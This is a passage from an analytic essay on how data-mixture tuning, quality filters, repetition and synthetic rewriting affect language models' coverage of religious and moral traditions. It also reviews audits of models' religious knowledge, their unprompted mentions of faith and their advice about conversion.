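A quality filter then chose pages separately within each topic, so it could not change the balance between topics. The filter again used chatbot conversations and Reddit explanations as its examples of good text. It was more likely to keep a religious page the more that page resembled an assistant's answers.

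Ettinger and colleagues held that any valuable source with too few tokens to make a difference in pretraining is better saved for midtraining. Their midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens targeted mathematics, code, question answering, instruction following and step-by-step reasoning. Synthetic mathematics and code each made up about a fifth of it. A collection of moral philosophy or rabbinic rulings would have been too small for pretraining and outside the areas midtraining targeted.

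The tuning method behind Olmo 3 appears in full in Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*. Like RegMix, it starts with many small models trained on random mixtures. For each test, it then fits a formula for the loss,

F(w) = c + exp(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₖwₖ)

where a negative coefficient aⱼ means that more text on topic j improves the result. The final mixture is the one that minimizes

average of F over all tests + λ × (distance from the natural shares)

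while keeping every topic below a fixed number of epochs, usually four. The distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets how much it counts.

The distance term has a consequence for religion. If gⱼ is the amount by which a little more weight on topic j would raise the average predicted loss, some calculus shows that the best weight for any topic below its limit is proportional to

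sⱼ × exp(−gⱼ / λ)

where sⱼ is the topic's natural share. Two topics with the same effect on the tests therefore keep the ratio they had on the web. When the tests don't distinguish between topics, their relative weights still depend on their volume.

The volume of text matters even more within a topic. All religious pages share one weight, so Christian and Buddhist pages stay in their natural proportion whatever the total for Religion, unless the quality filter treats them differently. A developer who no longer weights topics by token count can still, in effect, be weighting individual religions that way.

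Chen and colleagues also varied the limit on repetition. With a strict limit, their method gave Literature a fairly large weight. As they loosened the limit, it gave more weight to software development and less to Literature. They conclude that topics like Literature had received weight mostly because there was too little of the more useful text. In this setup, philosophy gets a larger weight when developers don't have enough code.

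Developers have strong commercial reasons to tune mixture weights. In the Olmix experiments, the best mixture matched the performance of the natural mixture in about a third as many training steps. The experiments measured performance on 52 tests of mathematics, code and commonsense question answering.

In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) report the most extreme result. Their method estimates how much each topic contributes to a chosen benchmark and drops every topic whose contribution is below average. They applied it to the corpus and 24 topics of Wettig and colleagues, with HellaSwag as the target. The simplest version put all the weight on four topics: Health, Home and Hobbies, Food and Dining, and Adult. It scored 54.3%, the same as the natural mixture. A version that spread the weight more widely added Social Life, Fashion and Beauty, Games, and Industrial, and scored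 56.8%, slightly ahead of RegMix and Olmix. Neither version included any text labeled Religion or Crime and Law.

Nobody would train a general-purpose assistant on that mixture, and Baniecki and colleagues used it only to compare methods. The method worked as intended, finding text that helps a model complete descriptions of everyday activities. A topic's weight in a tuned mixture measures how useful it is for the chosen tests, and pornography can be more useful for a test than scripture or case law.

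### What the targets leave out

Religion's share of the text ranged from 0% to 8.1%, depending on the target and the filter. The researchers did not set out in any of these experiments to change how well a model represents a moral tradition, and none of the objectives measures it. The changes to the shares of religion, law and philosophy are side effects of attempts to improve other abilities.

MMLU comes closest to an exception. It includes questions on world religions, philosophy and jurisprudence, though these mostly test recall. It also includes questions about whether a character in a short scenario does something clearly wrong by ordinary US moral standards as of 2020. Tuning a mixture for these scenarios would favor text that helps a model predict one country's conventional judgments, with no benefit from text that helps it argue as a Confucian or a Quaker would.

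A generally more capable model may understand every tradition better, in which case the best mixture for mathematics and code may also be the best one for moral reasoning. This is plausible for general skills that many kinds of text share, but much less so for knowledge of a particular legal code or commentary. None of these studies scored its models on reasoning within a tradition, so none tested this.

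The methods would allow other goals. A developer could add a test of religious or ethical reasoning to the list, but as one test among 53 it would account for less than 2% of the average. Setting a minimum weight for a topic would have a more certain effect. In Olmix, this would require one more constraint, much like the existing limit on repetition. To protect a particular tradition, the developer would first have to separate its text from the rest of the religious pages.

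### Whose writing the filters remove

Filters also affect which people appear in the training text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to samples of English web pages and counted the mentions of real people that each removed. They looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database, and compared Westerners with people from formerly colonized countries or from minorities with roots there.

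Filters meant to remove harmful text removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. One such filter, a list of mostly sexual words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Quality filters removed far more text, and they removed mentions of men more often. One that selected for similarity to Wikipedia removed 17.2% of mentions of men and 11.2% of mentions of women in the post-colonial group, compared with 15.1% for Western men and 12.7% for Western women. The same filter kept more than 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so its measure of quality has little to do with moral content.

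The study has no figures for religion, and it counts the people mentioned on pages, not those who wrote the pages, but its details suggest how a filter might affect normative text. A second word list, aimed at hate speech, flagged any sentence that contained one of its terms, and the most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to". Such a rule would flag the line in Paul's letter to the Galatians that there is neither slave nor free, as well as many sentences in abolitionist sermons and family law judgments. The overall effect would be small, because this list removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, but it would be concentrated in texts about slavery and marriage.

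Ordinary cleaning rules can have similar effects. Ettinger and colleagues kept only web pages in English, which excluded most scripture and commentary in the original languages. They dropped pages with a lot of internal repetition, which helps remove spam but could also remove litanies and the discourses of the Pali Canon, which repeat long passages almost word for word. They also deleted most copies of any passage of 500 bytes or more (roughly 90 words) that recurred across the corpus. This might remove a long psalm from a sermon that quotes it in full.

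Lucy and colleagues (2024) collected website owners' descriptions of themselves and used them to measure how filters amplify or suppress writing by topic, region and occupation. Stranisci and Hardmeier highlight their finding that filters meant to keep only English can exclude people who write non-standard varieties of it. If a pastor in Lagos or an imam in Kingston writes in the local English, filters may therefore remove their work from the corpus before anyone assigns a weight to religion.

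## Does repeating a small source make a model learn it better?

Repetition helps a model learn a short text, but in published experiments most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen passes. This limits how much influence a developer can give a canon just by raising its weight. For example, four passes through a 32-million-token library of Christian classics (about 240 books of 100,000 words each) would supply 128 million tokens, or 0.0013% of a 10-trillion-token training run. Raising the library's share to 0.1% would take 10 billion tokens, or more than 300 passes. The other sources would lose only a thousandth of their weight, but the model would gain almost nothing from most of those passes.

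### What a repeated token is worth

The standard estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They assumed that each repetition of a text is worth a fixed fraction of the one before it. Adding up the repetitions gives, to a close approximation,

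D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. D′ is the effective data, the amount of new text that would have improved the model's predictions equally. The constant R*, about 15.4 in the experiments, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. While R is much smaller than R*, repeated text is worth almost as much as new text. As R grows, D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*), so a source is never worth more than about 16.4 times its value on the first pass, however often it is repeated.

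| Epoch | Value of this epoch (first epoch = 1) | Total value so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| 4th | 0.85 | 3.73 |
| 16th | 0.39 | 10.6 |
| 40th | 0.08 | 15.2 |
| 312th | almost 0 | 16.4 |

A direct comparison supports the figure for four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

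By this formula, 312 passes through the library would take up 10 billion tokens of training but be worth about 525 million tokens of fresh text. The library would make up 0.1% of the run but have the effect of fresh text making up about 0.005%.

Even that may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra epochs never do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs they could identify as harmed, and the formula overestimates the performance of some models trained for 44 epochs, whose predictions got worse partway through training. On the other hand, they repeated the entire training set, whereas a developer who upsamples a canon repeats one small source and keeps the rest of the text mostly new.

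### Repeating one source among many

Sedova and colleagues studied that situation in more than 2,000 training runs, using models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. Each run mixed a scarce source with a practically unlimited supply of general text. The scarce source was either a language (German, French or Swahili), a type of subject matter (mathematical web pages, Wikipedia or scientific papers), or high-quality text (the top few percent of web pages as scored by a filter). They varied each source's size and weight, and measured how well the model predicted held-out text of the same kind.

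In these mixtures, the best number of passes over the scarce source rose with the length of training and usually reached 15 to 20, far more than the four that developers had widely treated as the safe limit. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the general text, which keeps supplying new material while the scarce source repeats. Their own formula therefore discounts repeated tokens only in the scarce source.

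Smaller sources needed more passes in one experiment with two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The best number of passes was about 30 when the two held 20 million and 100 million tokens, and stayed below seven when each was 25 times as large. A wide range of repetition counts gave nearly the same result, so the exact number matters little.

Beyond the best number of passes, a model starts to memorize the source and gets worse at predicting held-out text. When this began depended on the number of passes, regardless of the weight and source size that produced it. Larger models reached that point in fewer passes, but their best predictions were still better than those of smaller models.

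For a library of 32 million tokens, these results suggest roughly 20 to 30 passes, or 0.006% to 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token run. This is a long extrapolation, because the longest run in the study had only 65.5 billion tokens, less than a hundredth as many. Longer training raises the best number of passes and larger models lower it, and we can't tell from the study which effect is stronger at the scale of today's leading models. Still, 300 passes is about ten times the highest optimum for any mixture in the study.

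One of the quality experiments compares repeating text with adding more text. The top 1% of pages came to 26 million tokens, a little less than the library. After 30 billion tokens of training, models trained repeatedly on these pages reached a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text at best. Models given the pages ranked just below them, between the 90th and 99th percentiles, reached 2.33. When the researchers cut every tier to the same size, the top 1% gave the best results, so the lower-ranked pages had done better because there were more of them. By analogy, a large collection of ordinary sermons might teach a model more about Christian writing than another hundred passes through Augustine.

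These experiments measure how well a model predicts new text, so they treat memorization as harmful. For someone who wants a model to quote the Psalms correctly, memorization is the goal.

### How many times a model must see a fact

A model's recall of a fact depends on the number of exposures, meaning how many times the fact appears during training. Exposures can far outnumber epochs, since a single pass through the web might include the capital of the United States a million times. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appears about 1,000 times. With 100 appearances, it stored half as much.

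Gaber, Dolev and colleagues got a similar result with more natural text in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026). They invented 2,048 facts (for example, that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks) and had a language model write 200 to 300 short documents about each. They scattered these documents through ordinary web text and trained models with 360 million parameters on the mixture. On four-choice questions in English, accuracy rose from 34% for facts the model had never seen to 96% for the most frequent ones. It climbed steeply over the first 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000.

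The command to love one's neighbor appears more than 1,000 times in pretraining data even if developers don't repeat any source, but an obscure passage in Gregory of Nyssa may appear only as many times as they repeat the book.

How well a model learns a source also depends on the rest of the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens useless filler, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact, but by only 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. They compare the marker to a website's domain name, from which a model can learn which sources are rich in knowledge. Labeling each text in a canon with its source would cost a developer almost nothing and might have a similar effect.

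Some facts are too rare for a model to learn. In Gu and colleagues' threshold experiments, one set of invented biographies contained about 32 million tokens, the same as the library. Even when the biographies made up 20% of the mixture and a model with 70 million parameters saw each one around 3,000 times, it learned almost none of them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model reduces its average loss most by storing frequent patterns, so it leaves out facts that appear too rarely.

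The threshold therefore applies to how often each fact appears, and a source's total share is a poor guide to that. This explains why Gaber and colleagues could teach a model invented facts that made up well under 1% of its training text. They used only 2,048 facts, and the most frequent appeared about once every 7 million tokens in each language. Gu and colleagues used 1.28 million biographies, and for a model of similar size, the threshold was one appearance of each biography every 320 million to 430 million tokens.

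Larger models can learn rarer facts, as *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also finds. Gu and colleagues found that a model with ten times as many parameters could learn facts that were roughly 14 times as rare. Extrapolating to 400 billion parameters, far beyond the models they trained, suggests that a model could learn a fact mentioned roughly once per trillion tokens, or ten times in a 10-trillion-token run. This suggests that a very large model could learn much of a canon from 20 or 30 passes, even though the canon would remain a tiny share of the run.

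When a source's share can't rise, a developer can still make each fact in it appear more often. With Wikipedia biographies held at 10% of the mixture, Gu and colleagues randomly removed half of them, and the model learned four times as many facts. Adding short restatements containing only a name, birth date and occupation led to a 20-fold gain. A developer with a fixed share of the mixture for Christian classics might do better to repeat a tenth of the library than to include all of it. Someone would then have to choose which works to keep, and Catholics and Baptists would choose differently.

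Seeing a fact in one language also does very little to help a model recall it in a language with a different script. In the small English–Arabic models trained by Gaber and colleagues, seeing an invented fact in one language helped recall in the other only about 1% as much as seeing it in that other language, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was about 6%. If models learn religious teaching the way they learn these invented facts, Arabic commentary on the Quran adds little to what a model can recall about the Quran in English.

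### Reciting a text and using it

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between reciting a fact and applying it. The researchers taught invented facts to finished models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions tested recall of the fact, and others required applying it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A lenient grader gave credit for any answer that stated the fact, and a strict grader gave credit only for answers that drew the right conclusion.

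When training repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict scores. The gap was only 3 or 4 points when training used 24 varied examples, made up of rewordings of the fact, questions about it and descriptions of its consequences. Training longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

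Varied examples also helped facts survive later training. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 facts one after another, then asked about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when it had learned each fact from a repeated statement, and 46% when it had learned each from varied examples. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept about two-thirds of the probability that training had added to the bare statement.

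Heavy repetition can destroy recall too. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes 100 epochs of continued pretraining for a billion-parameter model. The model's predictions of the text improved and then held steady, but its recall of the text's facts peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed. Both experiments altered finished models, so they may overstate the damage in pretraining, where a canon would be spread through trillions of other tokens. But variety also helped in pretraining experiments. In earlier work reviewed in *Facts in Stats* (2025), a model could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if pretraining had presented the fact in several different wordings.

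By this measure, repeating scripture word for word is the least useful kind of exposure. It should help a model recite "Blessed are the meek", but do much less to help it explain what meekness would require of a landlord whose tenant pays late. Sermons and rulings restate a teaching in new words and apply it to cases, much like the varied examples in the experiment. Commentary may therefore teach a model to reason within a tradition better than scripture does.

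### Saving the text for last

A developer can place a source near the end of training instead of repeating it more often. Blakeney and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and gave specialized sources more weight in the final stretch (*Does your data spark joy?*, 2024). Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code rose by six to eight percentage points, and the final stretch worked best at 10% to 20% of the run. Developers now routinely do this in a stage called midtraining.

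A small source makes up a larger share of the data in a short final stage. Four passes through the library would make up 0.13% of a 100-billion-token midtraining mixture, the size used for Olmo 3, which is enough to meet the 0.1% target. In K2-Horizon's 1.9-trillion-token midtraining stage, the same four passes would make up 0.007%.

But the model still sees each page only four times. Placing the source late in pretraining can help because the model has seen it more recently. *Facts in Stats* describes an experiment in which invented facts, inserted during pretraining, gradually faded unless the model saw them again. Late placement can't supply the hundreds of exposures that small models needed, or the variety that makes knowledge usable. Post-training also comes afterwards, and O'Neill and colleagues found that whether a model retained a fact depended mainly on how they taught it later facts.

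Developers of general models have used late training stages and extra passes for other things. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI scored web pages with a quality filter, then repeated the highest-scoring pages in each topic several times and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. The filter favored chatbot-style text, so a page of scripture would get extra passes only if it resembled that text.

*Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes a project with closer aims. The team trained Arabic-focused models from scratch on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Post-training covered religion, poetry, cuisine and dream interpretation, and included a dedicated set of Islamic questions and answers. The models did well on religious benchmarks, but the Arabic corpus may have contributed as much as the post-training data. That corpus is more than 200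 times the size of the Arabic portion of Common Corpus, and repeating the smaller source a sensible number of times could not supply as many tokens.

### Writing more text around a canon

A developer who can't find more text can generate it by having a language model rewrite what exists. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared ways of doing this in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), generating more than a trillion tokens in total. For each method, they rewrote web pages, mixed the results half and half with original pages, and trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

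| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as math problems | 15.3 |
| Rewritten as tables | 14.8 |
| Rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Rewritten as lists of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| *Best existing web corpus, not rewritten* | *13.8* |
| Condensed | 13.2 |
| Paraphrased in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Summarized | 13.0 |

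Plain restatement did worse than good web text, and formats that reorganized the material for teaching did better. Religious communities have used such formats for centuries. A catechism sets out doctrine in questions and answers, and rabbinic responsa are replies to practical questions. But these results can't show that a synthetic catechism would work equally well, because the researchers rewrote general web pages and tested for skills like arithmetic. The format that did best was math problems, which would teach little about a subject like grace.

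Niklaus and colleagues also found that small generators were good enough. With the math format, a generator with a billion parameters gave slightly better results than one with 27 billion, so rewriting a canon many times would take little compute. But I expect errors to matter more in doctrine than in general web text. A small model that confuses two positions on the Trinity could put the same error into thousands of documents.

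Rewriting makes the 0.1% target reachable. The table shows how much distinct text a developer would need to fill 10 billion tokens at different numbers of repetitions, and how much of that text would have to come from outside the 32-million-token library.

| Passes through each text | Different text needed (million tokens) | Share from the library | Share from new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
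| 15 | 667 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 20 | 500 | 6.4% | 93.6% |
| 30 | 333 | 9.6% | 90.4% |

Repetition alone can't give a short canon a large share of a modern training run. Even with 30 passes over the classics, there would have to be more than nine times as much new text as classical text. Most of any large share therefore has to be writing about the canon by other people or by a machine.

Christianity already has that writing. At 20 passes, the missing text comes to about 3,500 books of 100,000 words, and the web has many times that amount of Christian commentary. A developer would only need to select from it, although the selection would favor some churches over others. A tradition with 50 books has no comparable body of commentary, and its members couldn't write thousands more books in time for the next model.

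A language model could write them in days, but its commentary would reflect what it had already learned about the tradition. If most of its training text on Theravada Buddhism came from meditation apps, it would explain the Pali Canon the way those apps do. Varied wording makes synthetic text effective, but it would also make mistakes easier to learn, because the next model would be trained on the same misreading in hundreds of wordings. Members of the tradition could review samples or write the generator's instructions. Without them, the developer's choice of generator and prompt would determine how the next model interprets the canon.

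## How do current models represent moral traditions?

Current models handle questions about the Bible well and can respond from a Christian perspective when asked, but they seldom bring up religion unprompted. They do worse on Islamic law, and their moral judgments match local opinion less closely in Hindi and Arabic than in English. Most of this evidence comes from audits, in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to finished assistants and grade the answers. Audits rarely show whether the training text or post-training caused the behavior.

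### What models know

Models now outscore people on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, according to *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), which evaluated 46 models for the Gospel Coalition, a network of evangelical churches. Multiple choice is an easy test of recall because the right answer is among the options. Still, we would expect this result for a text that people quote all over the web.

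Islamic law has harder tests. *JaleesBench* (2026) summarizes two of them. IslamicMMLU has 10,013 multiple-choice questions on the Quran, jurisprudence and hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. IslamicLegalBench tests knowledge and reasoning across seven schools of law and 1,200 years of texts. The best model got 68% of IslamicLegalBench right and had a hallucination rate of 21%, which is serious for someone asking about divorce or an inheritance.

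The tests differ too much in difficulty to show that models represent Christianity better than Islam. Models might do just as badly on a test of the canon law of seven churches. But a shortage of text could be part of the problem. Much of classical Islamic jurisprudence is in Arabic, and in the experiments with invented facts described earlier, small models carried almost nothing over from Arabic to English.

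ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 short English cases, provides some evidence of how models represent moral philosophy. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports how well 13 open models agreed with its human labels, using F1, a measure that equals 1 when agreement is perfect. In English, the scores were 0.77 for duties and for justice, 0.87 for utilitarianism, 0.92 for virtue and 0.93 for common sense. The cases are simple. A typical one on duty gives a request and an excuse, and the model decides whether the excuse is reasonable, so a model could score well and still be unable to defend Kant against a good objection.

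### Arguing from within a tradition

Graham and Noble asked moral questions with and without religious context. For example, they asked whether adultery is wrong if the user's spouse fully agrees to it, and also whether it is wrong *in Christianity*. Adding the context raised the average ethics score from 2.3 to 3.9 out of 5. The models evidently had much of the knowledge needed for a Christian answer and used it when asked for one. However, The Gospel Coalition grades by evangelical standards, and other Christians would mark some answers differently, especially on sexual ethics.

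A second Christian benchmark is weak evidence that models reason poorly as Christians, because it mostly measures something else. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which comes from Gloo, a company that sells faith technology. Gloo also tunes its own models on Christian material and advertises that they beat others by more than 30 points on faith, so it has a commercial interest in finding that general-purpose models fall short.

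Twenty models answered 807 questions covering seven dimensions of a good life. About 43% of the questions had factual answers and the rest were open-ended. Other models graded the answers by two standards, a general one and a Christian one. Both standards combine the grades with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results, so grades of 90 and 40 average 60 instead of 65. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

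| Dimension | Points lost | General standard | Christian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| Character | 10 | 66 | 56 |
| Relationships | 11 | 84 | 73 |
| Finances | 16 | 83 | 67 |
| Meaning | 19 | 74 | 55 |
| Happiness | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| Faith | 31 | 79 | 48 |
| *Overall* | *17* | *78* | *61* |

The prompts did not ask the models to answer as Christians. In one example, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend. The typical answer suggests journaling, therapy and time, and says that letting go of resentment helps the person who forgives. This answer scores well on the general standard but loses points on the Christian one, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping and mentions neither Scripture nor reconciliation. An answer that cites Ephesians and suggests praying and talking to a pastor scores high on the Christian standard.

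Much of the drop therefore follows from the design. An answer written for a general audience will lose marks under a rubric that rewards one tradition's reasons, and a Muslim or Buddhist rubric would presumably produce a drop too. Skytland and colleagues acknowledge that models can write confessional answers when prompted, and report that scores on factual questions stayed high. The benchmark measures how far a model's default advice is from Christian advice. The distance is small for health, where the two largely agree, and large for happiness, which the models tend to equate with personal fulfillment.

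A direct test of reasoning within a tradition would assign the model a particular school of thought and have scholars from that school grade its answers. The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026), from the ZeMKI research center at the University of Bremen, contains material for such a test. Four models answered a religious question as each of six Christian and six Muslim theological personas, ten times for every combination of model, persona and means of access, for a total of 960 answers. Graders could check whether the answers follow the reasoning of each persona's school, and whether the ten answers from each combination take the same position.

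### Religion when nobody asks

The most detailed study of unprompted use is the AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark, released in May 2026 by CEFE-AI, a consortium of researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, all religiously affiliated universities. The consortium says it is not a proselytizing effort (CEFE-AI, 2026).

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, started from 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. They used a language model to find serious personal and moral questions that didn't mention religion but for which a strong answer probably would. They checked these by hand and then added questions from consortium members, such as Jewish contributions about dress codes at work, choosing whom to marry and coping with a death. They chose 150 of the resulting 343 questions for the benchmark. Examples are "How can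 I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "What happens after we die?"

Twenty-seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered every question once, without any further instructions. A grading model scored each answer 1 if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.084, meaning that about one answer in 12 mentioned religion. Most models scored close to 0.1.

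For comparison, Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 US adults (between May 5 and 19, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, 2026). Each person rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average was around 3 (maybe). They also converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. One question came from a user who had made a lot of mistakes in the past year and wanted to know what to do. It scored 0.63 for human expectations and 0.04 for the models, meaning about one model in 27 mentioned religion.

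Models clearly mention religion less often than these respondents expected, but the benchmark exaggerates the gap because Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 questions on which people and models differed most. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, not about an answer from an AI system. Someone might expect a friend to mention prayer but prefer that a chatbot didn't. The grading may also have been too strict. GPT-5.4 scored zero for suggesting that the user who had made mistakes talk to a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor or mentor.

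Wingate and colleagues also conclude that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death or truth than for practical ones about grief or marriage. If so, models treat religion as a topic in philosophy and leave out its use in daily life. But the paper is inconsistent about grief, which its results section lists among the topics with higher scores and its discussion lists among those with the lowest.

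### Advice about changing religion

The consortium's second study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), is about users who do mention religion. A simulated user said that they had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another. The 14 groups, which included atheists and agnostics, made 182 ordered pairs. Twenty models answered each one, giving 3,640 responses. GPT-5.4 rated the responses from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28.

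On average, the models encouraged people to join Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism more than to leave them. They did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower. For atheism, the odds were 103% higher for leaving and 17% lower for joining.

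These averages hide a lot of disagreement among the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavored it, so on average Buddhism looks neutral. For nine of the 14 groups, the models fell short of the 75% agreement the researchers required to rank a group. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of any kind, while all the others tended to encourage them.

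The amount of text about a group doesn't seem to predict how models treat it. There must be far less English text about Bahá'ís and Sikhs than about Catholics, yet all three groups did well. Atheism, a common subject on the English-language web, did badly. The content of the text may matter more. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and of the psychological costs that former members report. A model could easily learn such points from critics and former members, and more of the same criticism would hardly make it friendlier to the group.

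Israelsen and colleagues don't call these differences bias. Good advice would differ from pair to pair, because some religions don't seek converts and some demand much more of their members than others. A user may need a warning about a group that makes leaving hard.

### The same question in different languages

A model's moral judgments also depend on the language of the question. Farid and colleagues tested this in six languages. Some of their tests were translations, and one, UniMoral, used dilemmas and majority judgments collected separately from speakers of each language. The models' agreement with those judgments was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

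The low scores are weak evidence of Western values. UniMoral offers two actions for each dilemma. If people chose each action equally often, flipping a coin would score about 0.5, and always choosing the first action would score about 0.33. The Hindi result therefore looks like a failure to understand the dilemmas or follow the instructions, and some of the Arabic shortfall may have the same cause. The dilemmas also differed between languages, so the English ones may have been easier.

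Answers in Russian scored highest, at 0.51, on a test that might have been expected to favor answers in Chinese, since it originated in Chinese and uses Chinese judgments as the standard. English, Chinese and Spanish were close behind. But this test also has two possible answers, so the best score is close to chance and the ranking means little.

Farid and colleagues then looked at how the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its judgments. Another model scored each explanation for ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for well-being, had the largest share of the total in every language except Hindi, at 38% to 56%. In Hindi, reasoning from duty had the largest share, at 38%. Divine command theory, which holds that actions are right because God commands them, never exceeded 3%, even in Arabic. Explanations in Chinese showed no clear emphasis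 on harmony, a central Confucian value.

The prompts may explain part of this uniformity. Several tests specified which kind of ethics the model should apply, such as utilitarianism or duty, and used the same instruction in every language. None of the listed options was religious. However, the findings fit an earlier survey comparison that *FaithfulBench* (2026) describes, in which one model's default opinions were closer to those of people in the United States and several European and South American countries than to those of people elsewhere.

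A model's answer in Arabic may be less reliable than its answer in English without being any more Islamic. If the cause is the model's weak Arabic, more Arabic text of any kind might help, including text with no moral content.

### Training text or post-training?

In 2025 the Gospel Coalition asked seven chatbots seven common questions, such as "Did Jesus rise from the dead?", and had seven Christian scholars grade the answers. Its *AI Christian Benchmark* reports that DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity guided readers toward Christianity, that Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.7 guided them away from it, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave several religions roughly equal space.

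The project team said in its presentation to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) that it had expected little variation between the models because they use similar technology and data. It attributes the differences mainly to people's decisions during post-training and to preferences for some sources over others.

That is a reasonable guess, but the Gospel Coalition didn't test it. Most AI companies don't publish their training mixtures, so outsiders can't confirm that the data was similar. Even the choice of quality filter changes how much religious text the training data contains. Perplexity also searches the web before it answers, so its results depend on more than training. The Gospel Coalition takes nearly identical opening sentences as a sign of human interference, but post-training can produce a stock phrase that nobody wrote.

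The effect of naming Christianity in the prompt is better evidence. Adding a short phrase to the question can't give a model knowledge it lacks, so the rise from 2.3 to 3.9 must come from knowledge the model already had but didn't use by default. For Christianity, at least, adding more scripture to pretraining seems unlikely to fix this.

Even so, pretraining could have produced the default. If most web pages on saving a marriage recommend counseling and never mention God, a model trained only to predict web pages would leave God out too. The religious audits tested only finished assistants, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Researchers could do this by putting the AllFaith questions to an open model, such as Olmo 3, before and after post-training.

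Israelsen and colleagues divided the variation in their ratings by source. The religions being left and joined accounted for 30%, regardless of which model was answering. Another 15% came from differences in how encouraging the models were overall, and 21% from differences in how particular models treated particular religions. The remaining 34% was unexplained. The researchers doubt that pretraining data alone could make models differ this much, and suppose that post-training plays a crucial role. The 30% shared by all models could come from similar training text or from real differences between religions.

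Gloo's results also differ by developer. Under the Christian standard, xAI's two models each lost 22 points, Anthropic's four lost 16 to 19, and DeepSeek's two lost 13 or 14. But a company's models tend to share both training text and post-training methods, so either could explain this pattern.

Grok 4.20 was the outlier in both consortium studies, mentioning religion unusually often and treating religions unusually unequally. Wingate and colleagues suggest that training on posts from X, where people often argue about religion, might explain the mentions. But both studies also included Grok 4.3, which presumably learned from X too, and neither singled it out. This casts some doubt on explanations based on training data.

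Graham and Noble found that by 2026, Chinese models no longer beat Silicon Valley models on theological reliability. The amount of Christian writing online can't have changed much in the year between the two evaluations, so developers' choices are more likely to be the cause, although the second evaluation also covered many more models.

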